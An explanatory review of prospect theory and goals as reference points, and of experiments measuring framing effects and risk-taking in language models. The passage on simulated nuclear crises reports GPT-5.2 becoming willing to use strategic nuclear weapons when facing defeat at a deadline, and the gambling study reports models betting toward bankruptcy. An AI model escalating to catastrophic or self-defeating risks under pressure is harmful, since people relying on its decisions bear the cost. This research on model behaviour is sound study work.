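# Goals as reference points in language models' risky choices

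## Prospect theory and goals as reference points in human choice

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. The reference point is often what a person already has, but it may also be a goal. Someone with a target may then feel any result below it as a loss, and people facing losses often accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. Researchers now give language models similar choices, but do not yet know whether a target also makes the models more willing to gamble.

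### The value function

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many repetitions, so a 50% chance of $40 has an expected value of $20. A person who prefers a sure $20 to that gamble is risk averse, and a person who prefers the gamble is risk seeking. Economists long explained such preferences with expected utility theory, in which people attach a utility to each outcome and weight it by its probability. In prospect theory, people instead attach a value to each gain or loss and multiply it by a "decision weight" rather than its probability.

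Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss x the following form:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the distance from the reference point. The exponent α is below 1, so each further dollar counts for less than the one before it. This diminishing sensitivity applies to both gains and losses. For example, going from a $10 loss to a $20 loss hurts more than going from a $110 loss to a $120 loss. The factor λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 1 a loss weighs as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 2 it weighs twice as much.

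The usual values of α and λ come from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the point at which the student switched, which gave the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the student found as good as the gamble. The median certainty equivalent was $36 for a 50% chance of winning $100, and a loss of $42 for a 50% chance of losing $100. Both amounts are smaller than the expected $50, which indicates risk aversion for the gain and risk seeking for the loss. At probabilities of 50% and above, all 25 students tended to be risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses.

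Further questions mixed gains with losses. The median student would accept a coin toss that might lose $100 only if the possible win was at least $202. When Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to each student separately, the median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. They also found that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. This can make a small chance of a prize attractive and lead people to pay to avoid a small chance of a loss.

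These numbers have become standard inputs in later work, though they are medians from a small and unusual group. The students' answers were also noisy, with valuations of the same gamble in different sessions correlating at only 0.55 on average.

### What a goal does to a choice

Suppose a person has $100 and can take either a sure $20 or a 50% chance of $40. Both options have an expected value of $20. If we set probability weighting aside for now and use the $100 in hand as the reference point, the sure amount is worth 20^0.88, or about 13.96, and the gamble is worth half of 40^0.88, or about 12.85. The person therefore takes the sure $20.

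If the same person has a goal of $200 and the goal serves as the reference point, the sure amount leads to $120, which is $80 short, so its value is −2.25 × 80^0.88, or about −106.4. The gamble leads to $140 or $100, which are $60 and $100 short, so its value is −2.25 times the average of 60^0.88 and 100^0.88, or about −106.0. The gamble is now the better option, although the money on offer is the same.

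Every outcome in this second comparison lies below the goal, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels. Without λ, the loss is 47.13 for the gamble and 47.28 for the sure amount, so the gamble is slightly better. The risk seeking therefore comes from diminishing sensitivity. For someone $80 short of the goal, winning the gamble removes 10.58 units of loss, while losing it adds only 10.26.

Loss aversion matters when a gamble can end on either side of the goal, and there it favours caution. With a goal of $120, the sure $20 meets the goal exactly, while the gamble ends $20 above or below it. If λ were 1, both options would be worth zero. With λ at 2.25, the gamble is worth −8.73, well below the sure amount's zero. The table shows the same choice under four reference points.

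| Reference point | Value of the sure $20 | Value of the 50% chance of $40 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (money in hand) | 13.96 | 12.85 | Sure amount |
| $120 | 0 | −8.73 | Sure amount |
| $140 | −31.41 | −28.90 | Gamble |
| $200 | −106.39 | −106.03 | Gamble |

Even in theory, a goal's effect on risk-taking depends on where the goal lies relative to the outcomes the options can produce, so a goal does not always make people gamble.

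The predicted effect is also modest. The smallest sure amount the person in the example would accept instead of the gamble is $18.20 with no goal, $20.30 with a goal of $200, and $21.80 with a goal of $140. Probability weighting would raise the $200 figure somewhat, because the 1992 estimates give a 50% chance of the larger loss a weight of about 0.45. A person with a threshold objective, who cared only about the probability of reaching $140, would refuse any sure amount below $40. Very large shifts toward gambling in an experiment would therefore be more than the value function alone would produce.

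### From the status quo to the goal

Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point comes from. Tversky and Kahneman noted that there was no formal theory of framing, the stage at which a person works out what the options are and what to compare them with. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, lists the status quo, past consumption, recent expectations and goals as the main candidates. These overlap, since goals and expectations can shape each other.

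In *Goals as Reference Points* (1999), Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argued that goals act as reference points. They used short stories about people who performed equally well but had different goals. In one that Collins retells, Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Each does 35, gets very tired and stops. The reader has to say what emotion each feels. If the goal is the reference point, Sally has a gain of four and should be pleased, while Trish has a loss of four and should be disappointed, even though both beat their usual number by ten.

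The value function also implies that Trish has more reason than Sally to continue. With the 1992 parameters, which describe money and are used here only for illustration, one more sit-up is worth about 1.70 to Trish and 0.73 to Sally. If Trish had aimed for 65, the next sit-up would be worth only 1.32 to her, because each one matters less when the goal is far away. A goal should therefore motivate people most when they are just short of it.

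A later paper, *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, reports four studies of how people feel about their results when they have two goals at once, one academic and one for fitness. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity held for each goal separately. But succeeding at one goal and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the two feelings.

*Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (Larrick, Heath and Wu, 2009) studied how people choose gambles, rather than how they judge Sally's and Trish's feelings. It compared people with specific, challenging goals to people with easier or vaguer ones, such as the standard "do your best". That instruction is a good control because it also asks for a high result but gives no number that could act as a reference point. The people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and adopted riskier strategies, according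 to *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013), a review of the harmful side effects of goal setting.

The same pattern appeared in bargaining. A large demand is a gamble because it brings a larger gain if the other side agrees but makes the talks more likely to collapse. Negotiators with goals made larger demands, which destroyed value the two sides could have shared. Ordóñez and colleagues also cite work by Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec in which ambitious "stretch" goals led to more impasses.

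These results fit the hypothesis, but goals can affect people in ways other than moving a reference point, such as by directing their attention. Ordóñez and colleagues describe an experiment by Staw and Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph with both grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given an explicit goal for one of them. Similarly, someone with a profit target may choose the riskier option because the target draws their attention to the larger payoff, even if they don't feel the shortfall as a loss.

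Gambling under a goal can also be sensible. In one design from *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* (Jarecki and Rieskamp, 2020), people faced tasks such as earning at least $100 in five choices. The optimal strategy for such a task can differ from taking the higher expected value each time. For example, a person who needs $30 on the last choice cannot reach the goal by taking a sure $20. Participants' choices were close to optimal. Among the simpler models compared, a version of prospect theory whose reference point depends on the distance to the goal best described 63% of participants. Near-optimal planning and a goal-based reference point can therefore predict much the same choices, which makes it hard to tell from the choices alone which of the two produced them.

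Research on need has the same ambiguity. *You can't always get what you want* tested 115 young men and women and found that they moved from avoiding risk to seeking it when their need was high, whether they read about the payoffs or learned them by trial. Differences in general risk-taking did not account for the shift. The proposed explanation was risk-sensitivity theory, which comes from the study of animal behaviour. It holds that a forager that would starve on the average meal does better to gamble on a large one. The theory does not require a loss-averse or otherwise curved value function.

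Some experiments suggest that people below a target do not always see themselves as losing. In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, participants pursued two point totals at once. In one condition they started below the required totals and had to gain points, and in the other they started above them and had to avoid losing points. Participants who started below were cautious, favouring whichever goal was already in the better position more than the optimal strategy would. Those who started above took more risk than was optimal. These results suggest that the starting position remained the reference point and that participants saw each new point as a gain.

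Distance from the goal may also matter. In *Decision-Making Under Risk*, Yang (2005) had undergraduates play an investment game with financial goals. While they were making gains, they took more risk as their wealth grew, but this trend reversed when they came very close to the goal. The reversal resembles the $120 row of the table, where a sure amount reaches the target and a gamble might miss it.

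### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, used field data on marathon finishing times to look for reference points. Many runners hope to beat a round number such as four hours. If that number is their reference point, then at λ = 2.25 a runner heading for 4:01 gains 2.25 units of value from running a minute faster, while a runner heading for exactly 4:00 gains only 1 unit. More runners should therefore finish just under the round number than a smooth distribution would predict.

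The journal version of *Reference-Dependent Preferences* covers 9,789,093 marathon finishing times, which bunch at round numbers. Part of the bunching comes from planning and part from changes of effort near the finish line. Allen and colleagues found that other explanations, such as Boston Marathon qualifying times, the influence of other runners and pacesetters provided by organisers, could not account for the bunching. The broad shape of the distribution was consistent with parameters from laboratory studies.

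The sample is very large, but it provides evidence about effort, not gambling. Several models of reference dependence could reproduce the bunching, as could a jump in satisfaction at four hours. The bunching can occur without diminishing sensitivity, the part of the theory that produces risk seeking below a goal. Allen and Dechow (2019), in *Do males differ from females in the way they set and meet goals*, also found that male runners cared more than female runners about beating a round-number time.

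Other sports and school tests yield similar results. *Round Numbers as Goals* reports that professional baseball players change their behaviour at the end of the season to finish with a batting average just above .300. High school students are more likely to retake the SAT, an American college admission test, when their score falls just below a round number than when it falls just above one. Golf allows a cleaner comparison because the same player attempts similar putts for different scores. *Where There’s Hope, There’s Life*, an article about hope in health care, draws on a study of 2.5 million putts by professionals. They sink putts for par, the number of strokes a good player should need for a hole, more often than comparable putts to finish one stroke under par, as one would expect if missing par feels like a loss.

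Risk taking is harder to study outside the laboratory. Bhargava and Hyde (2023) note that researchers often lack data on what people believe about their chances, that choices about insurance or investments are complex, and that game shows may reveal little about ordinary decisions. They studied a workplace programme with all-or-nothing rewards for reaching a goal, where they had data on employees' beliefs and decisions. Beliefs also matter for the hypothesis, because a person who gambles when short of a goal may simply overestimate the odds of winning.

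### How general is loss aversion?

Loss aversion is the best-known and most disputed part of prospect theory. In experiments on risky choice, some researchers find that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, while others find about equal sensitivity to both. The effect tends to appear when one option is to leave things as they are. It weakens when people part with something they meant to give up anyway, such as money in a purchase.

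Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) reviewed the psychological evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and found that people respond more strongly to negative outcomes in some cases and to positive ones in others. They sided with David Gal and Derek Rucker, two critics of loss aversion. Which response is stronger depends largely on the reference point. The status quo need not feel neutral, since a person can be unhappy with it, and people may hold several reference points at once.

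Mellers and Yin (2023) built a theory around that observation in *Reference-Point Theory*. They asked people how they felt about the options and outcomes, and took the sure option as the reference point. When the sure option felt good, people were loss averse. When it felt bad, they were often "gain seeking", meaning that an improvement affected them more than an equal decline. Mellers and Yin point out that prospect theory can also produce both patterns if the reference point can move along the value curve. In the $200 example, for instance, rising from the disappointing $120 to $140 adds more value than dropping to $100 takes away.

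The dispute over λ therefore doesn't affect the prediction of gambling when every outcome falls short of the goal, because λ cancels. It matters more for predictions about gambles that might just clear the target, and for the evidence on effort, because the bunching of marathon times follows most directly from a difference in slope between the two sides of the goal. Experimenters testing for risk seeking below a goal should include targets that none of the options can reach, and should not treat an estimate of λ as a substitute.

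### Putting the same choice to a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An experimenter can test the effect of a goal by writing the $20 or $40 choice as three prompts: one with no goal, one with an instruction to do as well as possible, and one with a target of $200. The options are the same in each prompt, so a difference in the answers must come from the added words.

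Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary, and at zero the model gives nearly the same reply each time. The experimenter sends each prompt many times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, and counts how often the model picks the gamble. If the model picks it about half the time, 100 replies are enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If the developer makes the token probabilities available, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling.

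A hundred replies from one model are a poor match for a hundred human participants because they show how one system responds to one piece of wording. A different phrasing may change the result by more than the goal does, so a careful study varies the wording, the amounts and the story around them. New numbers also help because the famous problems of behavioural economics and their usual answers appear throughout models' training text. Models sometimes favour the first option or the one labelled A, so half of the prompts should present the gamble first and half the sure amount.

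A single choice between two options shows little about how strong a preference is. Tversky and Kahneman's method also suits models well. The experimenter varies the sure amount, finds the point at which the model switches options, and compares that point with and without the goal. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee whatever they chose, and reported that paying people according to their choices made little difference. That finding may not extend to models, because a model's choice between hypothetical sums may reflect a preference, a guess about what the user wants or an exercise in arithmetic.

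The kind of model matters for the same reason. A base model is trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. It may not answer a question directly, so the experimenter writes the choice as a passage that stops just before the decision and looks at how the model continues it. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through further training on instructions, human feedback or rewards. The assistant answers questions directly, but it has also learned what a helpful answer looks like, and it may treat a target in the prompt as an instruction.

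Reasoning models are trained to write out extended working before they answer. Given a choice between $20 and a 50% chance of $40, such a model may calculate that the expected values are equal and then use the goal to break the tie. Experimenters can read this working as well as the choice, though it may not be a complete record of what produced the answer. They can also compare a base model with the post-trained model that its developer made from it. The two models have much else in common, so the comparison can show whether the model responded to goals before post-training.

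## The case that language models have absorbed human risk preferences

Much of the text that language models learn to predict describes people deciding whether to take a risk. Suppose a match report reads "They were 15 points down with two minutes left, so the coach". To predict the next words, a model has to capture that coaches in that position usually take chances. The same goes for histories of wars and forum posts about investments. From enough of this text, a model could learn when people tend to gamble, even if it never read about prospect theory and had nothing like a feeling of loss.

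Payne (2025) built an experiment on this idea in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. He argues that language carries human judgement about when to gamble, so a model that learns the language also learns the judgement. For example, the proverb "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" advises caution to someone who already has something, while "desperate times call for desperate measures" advises risk to someone who is losing. If Payne is right, models should gamble more when the wording suggests losses, even in scenarios they have never seen. The effect should also differ between subjects, because people write about wars, sport and careers in different ways.

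### Payne's scenarios

Payne tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended "thinking", and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these, o3 and the thinking version of Claude are reasoning models. Payne wrote new scenarios so that they could not have been in the models' training data. Each scenario offered three options: a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5 points, so expected value alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

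Every scenario had a gain frame and a loss frame. In the merger scenario, for example, the model played the head of a technology company. The options increased the company's market share in the gain frame and prevented part of its loss of share to rivals in the loss frame. Diminishing sensitivity favours the certain option in the gain frame and the 25% chance in the loss frame.

Three scenarios were civilian and four were geopolitical, including a French version of a border dispute. Each model answered each frame of each scenario 25 times, for a total of 1,750 decisions. Another 800 decisions used mathematical notation instead of a story, bringing the total to 2,550. Payne excluded the 2.3% of replies that a program could not parse cleanly.

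To compare the frames, Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle option as 1 and the riskiest as 2, then subtracted the gain frame's average score from the loss frame's. A positive difference means the model took more risk in the loss frame, as prospect theory predicts. The largest possible difference is 2.

| Scenario | Chose the safe option, loss frame | Chose the safe option, gain frame | Difference in risk score (lowest to highest model) |
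|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute in French | 24.8% | 40.0% | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career transition | 87.2% | 41.6% | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The championship game produced by far the largest effect. Each model took the role of a head coach with two minutes left in the game. The models chose the riskiest play, an all-out offensive, in 0.8% of replies when the scores were level and in 85.6% when their team was 15 points behind.

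In the border and maritime scenarios, the model led a state whose rival had occupied disputed territory. It could negotiate, match the rival's forces or launch a major military operation. In the border dispute, the models matched the rival's forces in 74.8% of loss-frame replies and 32.5% of gain-frame replies. In the maritime crisis, the figures were 75.0% and 45.4%. But the models chose the riskiest option only once in more than 700 replies to the English-language geopolitical scenarios, although diminishing sensitivity favours that option when the outcomes are losses. Payne attributes this to the language of diplomacy, which also encourages restraint. The scoring may have contributed too, because if half of the disputed territory is worth 0.5 points, it is unclear what a prize of 2 points would be.

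The merger scenario showed almost no effect overall, and no model chose its riskiest option. In the career scenario, the effect reversed for all five models. When their industry was declining and laying people off, the models took a guaranteed job in 87.2% of replies. When emerging fields offered them a chance to advance, they took the guaranteed job in only 41.6% of replies and usually chose to look for something better through networking.

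By Payne's significance tests, the loss frame increased risk taking in 14 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, reduced it in 8, and made no clear difference in the other 13. The results do not fit well with Payne's conclusion that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The largest effect came from a civilian scenario, and the career reversal was about as large as the effect in the border dispute.

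### What the variation means

Payne treats the differences between scenarios as evidence for the theory. A model that had only memorised the textbook rule "people gamble when facing losses" would apply it everywhere, but these models seemed to follow the customs of each setting. Human framing effects also depend on the topic. Payne cites a study in seven European countries in which people were more cautious in a health scenario than in an equivalent one about a bomb.

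But Payne did not give the seven scenarios to any people. Without human answers to the career scenario, we can't tell whether the models learned the reversal from people or differ from people in this respect.

The two frames also describe different situations. A tied game differs from a 15-point deficit, and someone in a collapsing industry has a good reason to take a guaranteed job. The models may simply have given sensible advice for each situation.

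The value function also makes little difference to the choice in the championship game, because no play changes the score by more than 2 points. If the opponents would otherwise extend their lead from 15 points to 17, then with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters and no probability weighting, the all-out offensive is worth the same as a certain saving of 0.503 points, barely more than the certain 0.5 on offer. That small advantage could still decide between otherwise equal options, but the models may instead have been trying to win the game.

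When options have equal expected values, the choice between them is very sensitive to wording. In one reply to a territorial scenario, o3 calculated that every option was worth 0.5 points and chose to match the rival's forces. In another, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate. The experiment therefore shows how a story affects the choice between equally valuable options, but not how much expected value a model would give up. Measuring that would require Tversky and Kahneman's method of finding the point at which the choice switches.

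Payne also used two language models to check the written explanations for expected-value calculations, which they found in about 80% of the career replies but only 20% to 35% of the geopolitical ones. Models that calculated more often did not show reliably smaller framing effects, and framing affected the two reasoning models about as much as the others.

### Taking the words away

If the effect comes from the language of the story, it should disappear when the story is removed. Payne tested this by giving GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in symbols. The prompt gave a reference point, R = 0, and a current state, s₀, which was below zero in the loss version and zero in the gain version. The options offered a change, Δ, of 0.5, 1 or 2, with the same probabilities as in the story.

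When the models could call the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 replies and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to pick one, both chose the certain option in all 399 valid replies, whichever version they saw. Payne infers that framing effects come from the language of a scenario and that the models reason correctly without that language. Since nothing in the prompt favoured certainty, Payne thought the forced choices suggested a separate aversion to variance.

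The first inference is too strong because the prompt also contained the formula V(Δ) = Δ. This value function is linear, so every point counts the same, which rules out diminishing sensitivity and makes the decision maker risk neutral by definition. A model that declared the options equal was therefore following the instructions.

The loss version also contained no losses, because Payne defined Δ as the change from the current state rather than the distance from R, so every outcome was either an improvement or no change. Someone who judged these outcomes by Δ would see the same gains in both versions and have no reason to switch. The forced choices match what prospect theory predicts for gains, but a habit of breaking ties in favour of certainty would also produce them.

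Payne removed the story and added a rule at the same time, so either change could explain the result. A better control would state in plain words that the player is three points down, list the three options and leave out the value function.

### The same outcomes in different words

Later experiments kept the facts fixed and changed only the description. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used scenarios in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 hectares or 600 pieces of equipment were at risk. The safe option saved a third of the total. The gamble saved either all or none, with a one-in-three chance of success in two scenarios and a chance of between 10% and 50% in the others. Each scenario was described once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, so "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

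All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, with gaps ranging from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. So a framing effect can appear without the changes of situation in Payne's scenarios. But the effect was not stable, and for one model the gap changed by 50 points between paraphrases of the same scenarios. Letting the models read two short cards of further information reduced the gap in every model. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, however, so the models may have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to wording.

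Domingo, Chen and Hayes (2025), in *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to make 380 choices between a sure amount and a gamble. They also found that the models were more risk seeking when the choices involved losses. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, studied advice on high-stakes decisions. Stating the same probability as a chance of loss instead of a chance of gain changed the category of the recommendation in 32.4% of cases across seven models. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, so they were rarely direct reversals.

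Reasoning models may be an exception. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the wording influenced conversational models but not reasoning models. In Payne's experiment, it influenced both. One possible explanation is that a bare choice between amounts involves little besides arithmetic, whereas Payne's stories also included allies, reputations and careers.

### Textbook questions and newer models

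Payne's scenarios were new to the models but had no human answers for comparison. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, took the opposite approach and used established questions with known human answers. One pair comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper:

- You have received $1,000. Choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000.
- You have received $2,000. Choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

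The sure option leaves you with $1,500 in both questions, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. In expected utility theory, only final wealth matters, so the theory predicts the same choice both times. Most people take the sure gain in the first question and gamble in the second, because they treat the money they have just received as the reference point.

Bini and colleagues put both questions in one prompt and sent it to each model 100 times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human pattern every time. Llama 3 70B never did, and chose the sure option in both questions.

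This result matters for goals because the pair tests diminishing sensitivity, and the prediction of gambling below a goal depends on it. The evidence for loss aversion and probability weighting was weaker. On a question about loss aversion, Gemini gave the human answer 88% of the time and Claude 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama never gave it. None of the four showed the human pattern on probability weighting. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also found only weak and inconsistent loss aversion in nine mostly newer models.

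The full study covered twelve models from four families and six questions about preferences, including attitudes to ambiguity and delayed rewards. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Across the families, newer models gave significantly more human-like answers than older ones. Larger models also gave more human-like answers than smaller ones of the same generation, but this difference was not statistically significant. They did give significantly fewer rational answers.

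Ten further questions tested beliefs, for example by checking whether a model ignores sample size when judging evidence. The trend was reversed on these questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right.

The contrast helps the case that models have absorbed human preferences. If they were copying people indiscriminately, the better models should also have reproduced human errors about probability. A more capable model can work out the correct answer to a question about probability, but preferring a sure $500 is not an arithmetic error, so greater ability need not remove that preference. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback explains part of the trend in preferences, but they did not test this.

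Memorisation is a more serious problem here than in Payne's experiment because the paired question is famous, and a larger model may simply be better at recalling the usual answer. This objection applies less to another of the tasks, in which Bini and colleagues showed six models price charts for 1,000 randomly selected stocks and asked how much they would invest. Visually striking price movements, which also influence people, influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones. This is a human-like preference in an unfamiliar task, though it does not involve a reference point.

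### Instructions to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models by adding a sentence that asked each one to think of itself as a rational investor who uses the expected utility framework. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points. Asking the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered that share by 3.9 points.

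Longer instructions did no better. On the three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like answers by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The result also fits Payne's view that the wording of a prompt triggers a way of deciding, since the summary describes human choices in detail and the warning is only one sentence.

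Eleven of the twelve models date from 2023 or 2024, and the other, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2022. None is a reasoning model, so the trend towards human-like preferences may not have continued in newer models.

Some evidence suggests that more recent models have human-like risk preferences. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and analysed the 29 that were capable and consistent enough. The models answered surveys about risk, chose between lotteries, and responded to personal dilemmas such as whether to change career. A model's survey answers predicted whether it preferred riskier advice on the dilemmas, but its lottery choices did not. The same was true of 254 people. This suggests that a model's attitudes to risk are connected to each other in a human-like way, but it does not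 show that they depend on a reference point.

### Relative value in repeated choices

Models also judge outcomes by comparison when nothing in the prompt describes a loss. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, had models choose between slot machines to win as much money as possible. The eight machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Each pair appeared five times, and the prompt listed what both machines had paid in every earlier round. The models then chose between machines from different pairs, with the full record still in the prompt.

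One of these new choices was between the $18 machine, which was the better one in its original pair, and the $21 machine, which was the worse one in its pair. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs, even though it pays more. It did about as badly on the two similar choices higher up the scale, $24 against $27 and $30 against $33, but it chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in 90% of runs. Llama 2 70B, the other model that learned the task well, chose at about chance when the difference was $3. People make the same kind of mistake as GPT-4 Turbo in the experiment that Hayes and colleagues adapted for the task.

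The layout of the record had a large effect. When Hayes and colleagues added explicit comparisons, such as noting that one machine had paid $4 more than the other, GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in 3% of runs. Llama 2 70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in only 6 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing almost eliminated the bias. A similar instruction reduces the bias in people but does not remove it. The models could therefore work out the better machine from the record, but often didn't unless asked.

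In a follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same researchers tested four models on five tasks. They found a significant bias in four of the tasks when the prompt included explicit comparisons, and in two when it didn't. They also estimated how much weight the models gave to relative value, on a scale from 0 (only the amount of money matters) to 1 (only the comparison matters). The average was 0.26 with explicit comparisons and 0.13 without them, so the amount of money still counted for more. In a preliminary test, they found the bias in a base model as well.

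Hayes and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from patterns in human writing, the design of the models, or both. Their results support the first half of the goal hypothesis, that a model may value the same amount differently depending on what it is compared with. They do not test the second half, that an unfavourable comparison makes a model gamble, because the machines in the first study differed in average payout but not in risk.

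### From losses to goals

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a goal. Loss wording labels an outcome as a loss, but with a goal, the model has to compare each result with the target before it can treat the result as a shortfall. If a model has $100 and a target of $200, for example, the prompt still describes the sure $20 and the chance of $40 as gains. If human risk preferences come with particular words, as Payne argues, that comparison may not trigger them. People do not always treat results below a target as shortfalls either, as the experiment with two point totals suggested.

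Some of the prompts did contain goals, but they didn't isolate the goals' effect. Hayes and colleagues told models to win as much money as possible, which amounts to "do your best". In Payne's championship game, the coach wanted to win in both frames, so moving from a tied game to a 15-point deficit changed both the wording and the distance from the goal.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models and 75% of those with a deadline. This looks like taking more risk when about to miss a target, but a deadline also removes the option of waiting, and the results come from a small number of games.

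The direction of the effect is just as uncertain. The threat of losing made the models gamble in the championship game and made them cautious in the career scenario. A goal might do either, depending on the scenario. Models could associate a sales target with bold moves and a retirement savings target with prudence. But if a goal acts as a reference point, diminishing sensitivity should push models towards the gamble in both scenarios whenever every outcome falls short of the goal. Experimenters could distinguish between the two accounts by using the same amounts and target in several scenarios.

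## Experiments that give the model a goal

The most direct test of the goal hypothesis would give a model a numerical target, keep the options the same and vary only how far the model is below the target. A search of research preprints found no experiment of this kind. In the closest ones, the model sets its own target, receives a goal in words without a number, or runs short of money with no target. These experiments can't show how risk taking changes with distance from a target, but they show whether adding a goal makes models gamble more, and whether it always does.

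### A slot machine and a self-set target

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), in which Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play two gambling games. They looked for behaviour that clinicians associate with problem gambling, such as raising bets to win back losses, but did not claim that models feel any craving. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were closed models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have public weights, so the researchers could also study their internal activity.

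The first game was a slot machine. The model started with $100 and decided in each round whether to bet or stop. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. Stopping at once therefore gave the highest expected balance. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100.

Lee and colleagues tested every combination of five optional sentences in the prompt. One asked the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it. Another told it to maximise its reward. The other three suggested a hidden pattern, gave the payout, or gave the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 combinations under each of two betting rules, for a total of 3,200 games.

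When models chose their own bets, the target and the reward instruction each raised the bankruptcy rate more than the hint about a pattern or the stated chance of winning did. In a separate analysis of Llama and Gemma, the target raised the average bet by 5.0% of the model's balance, and the reward instruction by 5.6%. On this measure, asking for a target had no more effect than a general instruction to do well.

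### The investment game

The second game separates a taste for risk from a mistake about average payoffs. In each round, the model chose one of four options:

- a 10% chance of getting back 9 times the stake
- a 25% chance of getting back 3.6 times the stake
- a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times the stake
- keeping the money and ending the game.

The three gambles that Llama and Gemma faced all lost 10% of the stake on average, but they differed in variance (how widely the results spread). For the four closed models, every gamble also lost money on average, and the gambles with the highest and lowest variance had the same expected loss.

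Lee and colleagues prompted the models to set a target, to maximise their reward, to do both or to do neither. A model that set a target was shown it again in the next round and could change it. Lee and colleagues also varied the maximum stake between $10 and $70, and whether the model had to stake the maximum. The six models played a total of 2,400 games with each version of the prompt.

Asking the model to set a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% of games to 36%. The model also chose the highest-variance gamble more often, in 38–42% of decisions, up from 26–32%. When the model set no target, the bankruptcy rate stayed between 18.6% and 18.8% with or without the reward instruction.

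The models differ widely, which the average does not show. In this table, the first figure in each pair comes from games without a target and the second from games with one.

| Model | Went bankrupt | Chose the highest-variance gamble | Raised its target during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 49.5% | 44.6% → 64.2% | 35.4% → 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% → 33.2% | 35.8% → 51.4% | 2.1% → 51.6% |
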